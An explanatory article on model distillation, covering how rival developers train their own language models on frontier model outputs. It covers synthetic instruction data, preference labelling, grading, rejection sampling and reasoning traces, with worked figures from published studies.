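# How rival developers use frontier model outputs as training data, graders and reward signals

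## What a rival developer can take from a frontier model's answers

Distillation is the practice of training one machine learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The strongest current language models, called frontier models, belong to a few companies that charge customers for each request they send. A competitor can buy a model's answers in the same way and train its own model on them. Such a developer, here called a follower, may be a university group, a start-up or a large laboratory.

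Distillation is routine. Google, for example, makes its fast and cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Academics also distil commercial models, and most people in the field accept this as long as it doesn't lead to a competing product. Even Anthropic, which accuses three Chinese laboratories of illicit copying in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), calls the method "widely used and legitimate" there.

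A rival developer who pays for access to a frontier model can copy its answers, and can also have it write exercises, compare two answers or grade work against a list of criteria. All of these outputs can be used in training. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, defines adversarial distillation as the systematic, unauthorized use of a model's outputs or reasoning to help "train, reproduce, or improve another model". That definition is broad enough to include exercises, comparisons and grades, since they are also outputs.

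### How a language model is made

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. Developers train the model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, scientific papers and code, adjusting its parameters to predict each token from the ones before it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give an unusually complete account for an open model with 32 billion parameters. Pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage added 100 billion more, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and a further 100 billion prepared the model for long documents. These three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 H100 chips, and everything afterwards took about nine days. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole run would cost $2.75 million, not counting the research that led up to it.

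Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a further trained version of Llama 3.1, answers in two sentences and stops.

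Post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects requests paired with good responses and trains the model to predict the responses word by word. Preference training often follows, using pairs of answers to the same request, labeled to show which is better. The developer can train on the pairs directly or use them to build a reward model, a separate model that scores any answer it receives.

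In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model produces its own attempts. Each attempt gets a score, called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored higher. The reward can come from a reward model, a verifier (a program that checks answers) or a judge (a language model prompted to score answers). *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) compares fine-tuning on a teacher's answers to watching a chess grandmaster play superb moves in positions that a novice seldom reaches. It compares RL to playing one's own games and being told only who won.

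Between stages, the developer has to choose which version of the model to carry forward, which takes time and compute. For the fine-tuning stage alone, Ettinger and colleagues ran four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then spent roughly another 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming the results.

A frontier model's answers cannot replace pretraining. Toner says distillation cannot copy a model wholesale but lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of training. But those phases matter much more than their share of the computing suggests. Lambert cites OLMoE, a small open model whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its makers redid the post-training and kept most of the pretraining unchanged.

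### One coding problem, five uses

Suppose a follower wants its student to get better at programming. It asks a frontier model to invent an exercise and write tests for it. The exercise is to find the smallest number of rooms that can hold a day's meetings, given their start and end times. The tests cover three cases: an empty list needs no rooms, three meetings that all overlap need three, and a meeting that ends at ten can share a room with one that starts at ten. The frontier model has acted as an **author of tasks**. The follower can reuse the exercise as often as it likes, but an error in it does damage each time. If the last test wrongly requires two rooms, it will fail every correct solution the student writes.

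Next the follower asks for a solution. The frontier model returns a short explanation and a function that sorts the times and counts how many meetings are running at once. The function passes the tests, so the follower adds the exercise and its solution to the fine-tuning data. Here the frontier model acts as **author of examples**, the role most people have in mind when they say distillation. Tülu 3 is a well-documented case. According to Lambert, its fine-tuning set of about a million examples came mainly from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Such examples can also be added earlier in training, as Ettinger and colleagues did when they deliberately put instruction data and written-out reasoning into the midtraining mix.

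After some training, the student can produce its own solutions. It writes two, and both pass. One sorts the times, and the other steps through every minute of the day, which is correct but inefficient. The follower shows both to the frontier model, asks which is better and stores the verdict in its preference data. In this role, as a **labeller of preferences**, the frontier model writes no code, but the student learns from its verdicts which of its own answers to favour.

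The next stage is reinforcement learning. Suppose the student attempts the exercise eight times and three attempts pass the tests. The tests don't measure whether the accompanying explanation is accurate or the code readable, so the follower sends each attempt to the frontier model with a rubric, a written list of criteria, and adds the resulting score to the reward. Training then makes attempts that beat the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely. A **live grader** like this has to score new attempts throughout the run, because the student's attempts keep changing. It doesn't reduce the cost of generating those attempts, which Lambert argues is most of the computing cost of reinforcement learning in the February 2026 Interconnects newsletter essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The essay also argues that the attempts have to be the student's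 own.

The follower now has two finished versions of the student, trained with slightly different settings, and can release one. Both were trained on the meeting-room exercise, so a fair comparison needs a new variant in which rooms differ in size, along with a few hundred other new problems. The frontier model compares the two versions' answers and picks the better one for each problem. As **judge of finished versions**, it adds nothing to the training data, but its choices determine which version the follower keeps.

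These supervisory uses are fairly recent. According to Lambert, models of the GPT-3.5 generation were too unreliable to write or oversee training data at scale, and models became dependable judges only with GPT-4.

### Text in place of probabilities

Distillation originally meant something narrower. Three Google researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, introduced it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), with image and speech recognition in mind. A network of this sort computes a raw score $z_i$ for every possible output and converts the scores into probabilities:

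$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Raising it flattens the teacher's distribution $q_i$, so that the teacher's low-probability options still carry some information. The student then trains to minimize the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ are its own probabilities. This is smallest when the two distributions match. In a language model the outputs are tokens, and the sum is computed at every position in the text.

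Suppose a teacher model is naming a variable and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "start", 0.3 to "meeting" and 0.1 to "i". A student model with access to those probabilities learns all three from a single position, but a customer of a paid service sees only the token the teacher sampled, perhaps "meeting". The training target is then 1 for that token and 0 for every other, and the loss becomes $-\log p_{\text{meeting}}$. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text. *SODA* (2026) describes text-only access as the practical reality for models such as GPT-5 and Claude, and *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) rules out conventional probability-matching methods there for the same reason. Lambert prefers to call this practice synthetic data.

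Training on text sampled from the teacher at a temperature of 1 gives the student the same target as training on the teacher's full probability distribution, as Lu notes, because the loss on the sampled token, averaged over many samples, equals the full cross-entropy. The student needs more samples to reach that target when it learns from text.

Other losses are harder to make up by collecting more answers. A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can use them to score every token of an attempt that the student wrote, and so find the step where the attempt went wrong. This is on-policy distillation, and Lambert adds that it often requires the teacher and student to split text into tokens in the same way. A rival that has only text can use the frontier model as a live grader and ask for a written verdict on the attempt. It can also train a second model to tell the teacher's answers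 from the student's, and reward the student when that model mistakes the student's answers for the teacher's. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) describes this method.

Text also carries the teacher's style, which the student may not need. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), on models that operate web browsers, distinguishes the teacher's decisions, such as which button to click, from its phrasing and tone. The student imitates both at once, and a significant part of a small student's training goes to wording it would never have produced itself. In the meeting-room solution, the idea of sorting the times is useful to the student, but the teacher's style of commenting probably isn't.

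### Leverage

A student that improves after training on frontier outputs has not thereby shown that the frontier model mattered. It might have improved as much on material from somewhere else. What a use is worth to a follower is its leverage: the improvement it brings compared with the best alternative open to that follower. For a score $S$ on some chosen test,

$$\text{leverage} = S_{\text{with frontier outputs}} - S_{\text{with best alternative}}$$

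where both versions begin from the same student and cost the same to train. To take invented figures, let the student solve 40% of a set of coding problems at the outset. Solutions from a frontier model bring it to 55%. Solutions from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, bring it to 53%. The gain is 15 points and the leverage is 2. A before-and-after comparison would report only the 15.

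The best alternative to a frontier model depends on the use. Where a program can check the answer, a model judge adds little on correctness. For preference labels, the traditional alternative is people. Lambert estimates that a human label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while one from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while a model's labels are consistent but share the same bias. Human labels may also be the wrong comparison. If an open-weight judge is nearly as good and nearly as cheap, most of the price advantage comes from machine labelling in general, not from the frontier model.

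Leverage also depends on the follower's existing capabilities and computing power, and on timing. In the Interconnects essay, Lambert calls the benefits "very jagged". They can be massive for a capability the follower has no training pipeline for, but slight in mathematics, where plenty of models can serve as teacher. Claude's skill at long multi-step tasks was scarce in February 2026, but Lambert expected it to be less so within months. The Olmo 3 team spent millions of chip-hours generating synthetic data, much of it on a government supercomputer. A laboratory short of chips can't do this, so the same frontier outputs are more useful to it. Leverage can even be negative, since researchers have repeatedly seen a particular teacher's outputs make a student model worse for reasons nobody predicted.

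No one has published a figure for the leverage that the Chinese laboratories at the centre of the 2026 dispute gained from distillation. Toner told the Senate that it is unclear from the available information how much distillation contributes, and thought it unlikely to be the main reason those companies keep pace.

### Telling a follower from a customer

How much a use helps a rival developer is a separate question from whether the provider can recognize it. The provider sees each request and response, along with the account and the time, but not what happens to the response afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists answer generation, critiquing and automatic grading among the methods of adversarial distillation, but acknowledges that all the methods it lists also have benign uses. For each of the five roles, it is easy to think of an ordinary customer who would send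 much the same request.

| Role of the frontier model | Where its output goes | A customer with a similar request |
|---|---|---|
| Author of examples | Fine-tuning data | A programmer who needs working code |
| Author of tasks | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | A teacher setting exercises |
| Labeller of preferences | Preference data or a reward model | A company choosing between two draft replies |
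| Live grader | The reward for each attempt | A company checking its own chatbot's answers |
| Judge of finished versions | The choice of version to keep | A buyer comparing two suppliers' models |

Anthropic illustrates the difficulty of detecting distillation with a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights backed by complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but Anthropic says it recognizes distillation when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. A single request also can't show whether use is "systematic" or "unauthorized", the terms in OpenAI's definition, because the first describes a pattern across many exchanges and the second depends on a contract. Toner warns that many measures a provider might take would probably catch legitimate customers too.

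If traffic patterns are the main clue that a rival is using a frontier model's outputs, some of the five roles should be easier to detect than others. A rival that collects fine-tuning examples in bulk sends many similar requests. A rival that has the frontier model compare two finished versions of its own model on 500 problems may need only 500 exchanges, about as many as a careful buyer would send before signing a contract.

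## Instruction data written by proprietary chatbots

People are slow to write the requests and responses used in supervised fine-tuning, and they keep returning to familiar tasks, so researchers began having language models write them instead. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) described a method that later projects adapted.

### From 175 tasks to 52,000

The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one example. A program then drew eight instructions from the pool, normally six written by people and two by OpenAI's GPT-3, and put them in a prompt asking GPT-3 for more. For each new instruction, GPT-3 wrote an input (if the task needed one) and then a response. For classification tasks, it wrote the answer first and then a matching input, because writing the input first produced too many examples with the same answer. In tasks about spotting grammar errors,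 for instance, it usually wrote grammatical sentences.

The next step removed near-duplicates. The program compared each new instruction with the existing ones using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. In its simplest form, for texts of $m$ and $n$ words that share a sequence of $\ell$ words,

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

and an instruction had to score below 0.7 against everything in the pool. "Write a short poem about the sea" scores 0.92 against "Write a poem about the sea", so the program would discard it. "Write a poem about a lost dog" scores 0.62 and would stay.

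This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found a correct response in only 58%. Still, fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data raised its score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. OpenAI's own InstructGPT, trained on private user data and human labels, scored 40.8. GPT-3 had written the examples itself, so the gain can't have come from a better model's knowledge. Before fine-tuning, it mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop, and the examples mainly taught it to respond to a request.

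At Stanford, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) then used a stronger teacher in *Alpaca*. They had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 examples for less than $500, and fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them for less than $100. Five of the student authors compared the two models' answers blind, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to its teacher's 89. The group also warned that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher did, for example by wrongly giving Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

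LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley and several other universities, built *Vicuna* (2023) without the paid service. They collected about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT, and spent around $300 training a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. GPT-4 then compared Vicuna with ChatGPT on 80 questions and gave each answer a score out of ten. Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's, a result LMSYS called "fun and non-scientific".

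### Style without the facts

Results like these led many people to think that the big companies had no lasting advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from ShareGPT and other public sources. About 70 crowd workers blindly compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

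The results were very different on automatic tests of general knowledge, coding and factual questions, where the students did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 17 before any imitation and 10 after training on the broad collection, while ChatGPT scored 31. LLaMA's drop may be partly due to format, since the benchmark requires a few exact words and the model had been trained to chat. Gudibande and colleagues suspected a conflict of this kind.

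The students did pick up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the student trained on the most data and 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers who lacked the expertise or time to check answers mistook confident, tidy ones for correct ones. GPT-4 showed the same pattern when it judged answers, which is a reason to discount Vicuna's 92%.

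Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that a little fine-tuning only teaches it how to bring that knowledge out. Their imitation data was roughly a thousandth the size of the pretraining data. Fine-tuning on such data may even do harm, because training a model to state facts it never absorbed teaches it to guess. But they found that copying one narrow ability was much easier than copying everything. After training on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, the same 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 17 to 22, and the 13-billion one's rose from 20 to 27.

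### Where imitation began to work

The critique applied to small sets of chat data and weak base models, and developers soon changed both. In June 2023 Microsoft announced Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on about five million answers from ChatGPT and a million from GPT-4. Microsoft had prompted the two models to explain their steps as well as answer. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, Orca roughly matched ChatGPT, while Vicuna scored less than half as high.

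Later projects aimed their data at particular skills. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, compares its fine-tuning data with that of the previous version, Tülu 2, on Llama models with 8 billion parameters. With the new data, the score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 14.0 to 31.5, and the score for following precise instructions rose from 42.3 to 72.8. The score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, rose only from 61.8 to 62.1, although the score on a test of facts about less familiar subjects rose by six points. The base model still mattered a great deal, as the same data brought Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, to 49.4 on MATH.

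By 2025, models could learn problem-solving by imitation, contrary to the earlier claim. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on 2.3 million examples, most with long reasoning written by the open-weight models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Ettinger and colleagues report that after fine-tuning alone, it solved 69.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics contest. Preference training and reinforcement learning together added only two percentage points. The version fine-tuned to answer without long reasoning solved 6.7%. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that student models performed better after distillation than before it in most experiments, though not reliably on some logic puzzles.

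Facts remain harder to transfer than methods, but Olmo 3's short trial runs suggest that enough text can transfer them too. In one trial, half of the 10 billion training tokens were quiz questions that GPT-4o-mini had written from Reddit threads. Another trial, 5 billion tokens long, added reasoning that GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had written for mathematics and coding tasks. The table compares each trial with a run of the same length on web pages alone.

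| Test | Web pages only → with quiz questions | Web pages only → with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.6 → 58.8 | 55.2 → 53.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.4 → 21.2 | 18.4 → 26.8 |
| Competition mathematics (Minerva) | 6.1 → 4.5 | 6.3 → 13.6 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 16.0 → 14.5 | 7.9 → 19.5 |

Five billion tokens of quiz questions is more than thirty times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues tried, so the gain in knowledge fits their argument about scale. It isn't clear how much of that gain came from GPT-4o-mini, since the facts were already in the Reddit threads.

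### Rewriting existing text

Those quiz questions are typical of how developers now use frontier models. If someone on Reddit asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, and a commenter explains that the starch recrystallizes sooner in the cold, the model turns the exchange into a question with four options. The model only has to find the answer in the thread, so there is less room for errors like Alpaca's about Tanzania. Lambert's Interconnects essay describes most distillation as work of this sort, which uses a great many tokens to process and refine existing data.

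Tülu 3 combined existing training data with new data written by proprietary models. The team started with published collections of prompts and generally kept an existing response if a person or a frontier model had written it. Where a prompt had no response, or only one from a weaker model, GPT-4o wrote a new one. GPT-4o also wrote new mathematics problems with their solutions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Python programs for coding exercises. The team removed empty responses, responses that mentioned a model or its developer, and prompts that overlapped with its tests. When the team left out the exercises written for particular skills, the score for following precise instructions fell from 72.8 to 53.6. This shows that the exercises helped, but not whether GPT-4o wrote better ones than another model would have, because the team didn't test another model's exercises in their place.

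Olmo 3 relies more on editing. Besides the Reddit threads, it used GPT-4.1 to rewrite an existing set of worked mathematics solutions. It tested nine ways of rewriting them, and one of the lightest worked best. In that version, GPT-4.1 improved the clarity and formatting but kept all the reasoning. Training on the result, mixed with an equal amount of web text, added 5.5 points on MATH. GPT-5 helped select data by keeping only search questions that needed a search and had long, checkable answers. Simpler filters removed reasoning that broke off, repeated itself or mentioned another developer.

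A proprietary model may offer little advantage for plain rewriting. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to use a collection of mathematical web pages rewritten by Meta's Llama models, but its licence was too restrictive, so they used the same prompt with the open-weight Qwen3 instead. In a trial run, their version added 18.5 points on MATH, compared with 16.0 for the original, though their version was also larger.

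### When a better teacher makes a worse student

A weaker model can be a better teacher than a stronger one. *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and fine-tuned five small base models on each model's answers. Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters was a better teacher than the 27-billion version for almost every student, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion beat the one with 405 billion. In a separate comparison with six open-weight teachers, GPT-4 came last. Its student averaged 5.7% on two tests of chat quality, compared with 16.2% for the student of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

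Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's answers were too short for the judge, which was itself a GPT model. Length can't fully explain the ranking, though, because GPT-4 also came last on a score that corrects for it. Both tests measure which answer a judge prefers, and the 2023 experiments showed that this can be a very poor guide to correctness, so the ranking is weak evidence about anything beyond chat.

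The paper's main explanation is compatibility between teacher and student. It measures this by the student's average loss on the teacher's answers before training, which is high when the student assigns the wording a low probability. A score that penalized teachers for high loss predicted the results better than nearly all the usual measures, such as answer quality or length. Students also tended to learn best from teachers in their own model family.

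The same happens with reasoning. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter student scored 6.6 points higher with a large teacher than with a small one, but a 3-billion-parameter student gained only 0.3 points. Even smaller students could do better with the small teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that models with 671 and 235 billion parameters were often worse teachers than QwQ-32B. Teachers from unrelated families often did badly too, but neither size nor family was a reliable guide to choosing a teacher.

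*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two teachers that reason differently but are almost equally accurate, at 58.98% and 58.92%. Both are versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, one of them trained to reason more briefly. The brief one lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%, probably because it skipped steps the student still needed. A customer of a paid service couldn't copy the method, because it uses the teacher's token probabilities, but missing steps would presumably be a problem in text as well.

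A student model can also reach a point where it has nothing more to learn from imitation. When Ettinger and colleagues trained their fine-tuned Olmo 3 on more reasoning from Qwen3 32B, its performance got worse. The same reasoning became useful again when they paired it with worse answers for preference training.

A teacher's strength still matters. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap* compared teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters and found that where the larger one was much better at a task, its advantage usually outweighed any mismatch with the student. Followers therefore have reason to test teachers and data before committing to them. The Olmo 3 team considered 25 sources of mathematics data, ran 80 trials and settled on five. A laboratory that buys millions of answers from the top-ranked model without such tests may get little for its money.

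### Data already in circulation

A provider can close an account, but it can't take back answers that someone has already published. The Tülu 3 data, which includes responses from GPT-4o, is public. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a later model fine-tuned on an adapted version with 939,104 prompts, and Olmo 3's midtraining included 1.1 billion tokens of the Tülu 3 data. Neither team had to query OpenAI's service again for those answers. Withholding a dataset doesn't always prevent others from using the same material. LMSYS never released the Vicuna conversations, but other people assembled a copy of the ShareGPT data, and later projects used that. The Tülu 3 team excluded the ShareGPT data because the users who shared those conversations had not agreed to their use in training.

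New requests are also hard to restrict, because prompts such as "make this explanation clearer" and "turn this passage into a quiz question" are among the most ordinary things people ask of a chatbot. Volume may not distinguish them from ordinary use either. The Reddit questions came to 21.6 billion tokens, but an educational publisher converting its back catalogue into revision exercises might also send a great many similar requests. OpenAI's terms already prohibited using its models to develop competitors when Alpaca came out, and the Stanford group gave that as one reason to limit Alpaca to academic research. But Lambert wrote in February 2026 that no provider had taken action against a smaller model builder.

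## Worked solutions filtered by automatic checks

A program can check a mathematics solution by comparing its last line with a known answer, and can check a function by running it against unit tests. A rival developer can therefore ask a frontier model for several solutions to each problem, discard those that fail, and fine-tune its own model on the rest. Researchers call this rejection sampling. When a chatbot writes training examples about subjects such as history or cookery, most of its mistakes end up in the training data because no program can reliably spot them.

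Suppose the teacher solves a certain problem with probability $p$ each time it tries. The chance that it fails $k$ times in a row is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that $k$ attempts include at least one correct solution is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $k = 8$ this is $1 - 0.8^8$, or about 83%. A model that gets the problem wrong four times out of five will usually still supply a correct solution if the follower asks eight times. The follower pays for the failures too, so on average it buys five solutions for every one it keeps. The cost rises quickly for harder problems. If the teacher succeeds once in a hundred tries, eight attempts have only an 8% chance of yielding a correct solution, and the follower would need 299 attempts to raise that chance to 95%.

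### What a checker lets through

A verifier that checks only final answers removes solutions that end in a wrong one. It also removes some good solutions, for instance when the answer key has 0.5 and the solution ends in 1/2. It keeps solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

The meeting-room exercise shows how easily this happens. Its three tests cover an empty list, three meetings that all overlap, and two meetings that only touch at ten o'clock. A function that counts how many meetings overlap with the first one on the list, including itself, passes all three but is still wrong, because the busiest time may come later in the day. Given one meeting at nine and two at eleven, it would return one when two rooms are needed. A fourth test could catch the error, but a person or a model has to think of it.

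More bad solutions pass the check when the questions are multiple-choice, because a guess is often right. If a teacher model can work out 50 of 100 four-option questions and guesses at the rest, it gets about 12 more right by luck, so a fifth of the solutions that pass contain reasoning that doesn't support the answer. If it can work out only 20, it guesses another 20 correctly, and half of the accepted solutions are bad.

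Reading the solutions to remove those with faulty reasoning may not improve the student model. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) describes a test on multiple-choice questions about dates. The researchers picked out by hand the teacher's solutions that had correct reasoning. Students trained on this set did 5 to 11% worse than students trained on every solution with the right final answer. The paper attributes this to a trade-off between quality and quantity, since a stricter filter leaves fewer examples. The test was early and used only one dataset, so the figures may not carry over to current models.

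A checker also changes the mix of problems. Suppose the follower's problems are split equally between easy, hard and very hard ones for the teacher ($p = 0.9$, $0.2$ and $0.01$), and the follower draws eight solutions to each. On average it keeps 7.2 solutions to an easy problem, 1.6 to a hard one and 0.08 to a very hard one. Easy problems then make up 81% of the data, and the very hard ones, from which the student probably has most to learn, make up less than 1%. Keeping at most one solution per problem helps, but the easy problems still account for 52% and the very hard ones for only 4%. The follower can also draw more solutions to problems the teacher often gets wrong, or drop the easy problems.

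### The open reasoning datasets

Reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its final answer, became available in bulk once developers released models that showed them. DeepSeek published its open-weight R1 together with smaller models it had fine-tuned on traces, and many groups then tried to do the same with public data. OpenMathReasoning and OpenCodeReasoning, for example, gathered questions from forums and contest sites, while s1 and LIMO each used only about a thousand carefully chosen problems.

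*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025), a project that has released several generations of data, provides the most thorough comparison of methods. OpenThoughts-114K contains R1's solutions to 89,000 mathematics problems, 20,000 coding problems and a few thousand science questions and puzzles. The team matched the answers against reference answers, ran unit tests on the code and discarded the failures. OpenThoughts2-1M was less strict. It took 600,000 checked solutions from another public collection, OpenR1-Math, and added 200,000 unchecked ones from broader sources. OpenThoughts3-1.2M used Alibaba's QwQ-32B as the teacher. The table gives the scores of 7-billion-parameter students trained on each set, starting with the smaller collection that the project grew from.

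| Training data | AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-17K | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| OpenThoughts-114K | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThoughts2-1M | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThoughts3-1.2M | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

The last step used only a fifth more examples but raised the AIME 2025 score by nearly 15 points, so the improvement must have come mainly from better data. To find out what makes data better, Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments. In each, they produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5 model on them and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, coding and science. They changed one stage of the recipe at a time and kept whatever worked best before moving to the next.

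None of the many answer-filtering methods tested gave a significant improvement. These included asking a language model to verify each answer and keeping answers on which several attempts agreed. Every experiment aimed for the same number of examples, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result.

There are a few plausible reasons for this result. R1, the default teacher, was already good at such problems, so a filter had fewer errors to remove than with a weak teacher. A solution with a wrong final answer may still contain pages of sound working. Wrong solutions also come disproportionately from hard problems, so removing them makes the data easier. The experiments don't separate these explanations, and they don't show that a checker is useless with every teacher.

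Other choices mattered a good deal more:

- **Questions.** Depending on where the coding questions came from, the student's average on the coding tests ranged from 7.0 to 27.5. Using the best one or two sources worked better than mixing the best eight or sixteen. It also helped to select questions by how difficult a language model rated them, or by the length of a model's responses to them.
- **Samples per question.** Asking the teacher for many answers to the same question can enlarge a dataset at least sixteenfold, and the larger datasets produced significantly better students.
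- **Teacher.** QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1 even though it scored lower on the same tests.

The result on samples is useful to a follower, because good questions are scarce but a teacher can answer each one as often as the follower likes. It also means that some of the benefit of rejection sampling may come from drawing more solutions rather than from discarding the wrong ones. A follower that draws sixteen solutions per problem and keeps the correct ones has both added solutions and filtered them, so a comparison with a single unchecked solution can't separate the two effects.

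The result on teachers affects how much leverage developers of proprietary models have, because R1 and QwQ-32B are both open-weight models. The student trained on OpenThoughts3 beat the same-size model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by an average of 12.4 points over twelve tests. It also beat Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B, which was trained on 3.9 million examples and with some reinforcement learning, by 2.1 points. So by the middle of 2025, a follower had a strong alternative to a proprietary teacher in mathematics, contest programming and science questions.

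### Getting by with a weaker teacher

A good checker makes the teacher's error rate matter less. If one teacher solves 80% of a set of problems and another solves 20%, most of the second teacher's unfiltered data is wrong. A perfect checker keeps only solutions with correct final answers, so the weaker teacher can produce the same number of them with four times as many attempts.

Real checkers make mistakes. If a checker accepts every correct solution and also a share $f$ of the wrong ones, the proportion of accepted solutions that are correct is

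$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

With $f = 0.05$, this comes to 99% for the stronger teacher and 83% for the weaker one, so the checker cuts the difference between them from 60 percentage points to about 15. The difference grows if the tests are poorly written, but a follower with good tests and spare computing power can reasonably choose a cheaper teacher and sample from it more often.

That teacher can even be the follower's own model. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) describes how DeepSeek trained R1 in three cycles. In each cycle, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning, and the improved model generated better solutions for the next cycle. A frontier model's solutions could supplement or replace the data that starts such a process.

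This only works if the follower's model sometimes solves the problem. Even at a 1% success rate, it needs about a hundred attempts on average for each solution kept. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, the verifier gives them the same reward, so training can't favour one over another. Suppose fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises the student's success rate on a problem from 1% to 20%. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains a success then rises from 8% to 83%, by the same formula as before.

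Javaheri and colleagues found evidence of this in experiments on mathematics. They trained models on the same questions using either reinforcement learning or distillation, usually from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy in almost every case. Distillation raised pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts, by more when $k$ was large. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the highest accuracy, but they had the resources to test this combination only on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

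Their explanation is that the fine-tuning loss pushes the student to spread its probability over many approaches, including some that it often gets wrong. Reinforcement learning then concentrates it on the approaches that succeed. On this account, a follower who plans to use reinforcement learning can train on flawed solutions from the teacher, as long as they make the student likely enough to try the right approach.

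### Full reasoning or a summary

If removing wrong answers adds so little, most of a solution's value probably lies in the working before the final answer. In the meeting-room exercise, a full trace might include a first attempt that counts the meeting starting at ten before the one ending at ten, a check showing that this gives two rooms when one is enough, and a second attempt with the order reversed. A summary might include only the steps of sorting the times and handling ties. Training on the full trace gives the student an example of finding and repairing a mistake, which a student trained on the summary would have to learn elsewhere.

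Providers now mostly hide the full reasoning or show customers a summary. Google's Gemini quickly went from showing its traces to hiding them, and the Interconnects essay suggests that fear of distillation is the likely reason.

Anthropic compared training on full and summarized reasoning traces in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026). According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model has to fix real problems in existing software. With summarized traces, the score was 71.8%, or 8.6 percentage points lower.

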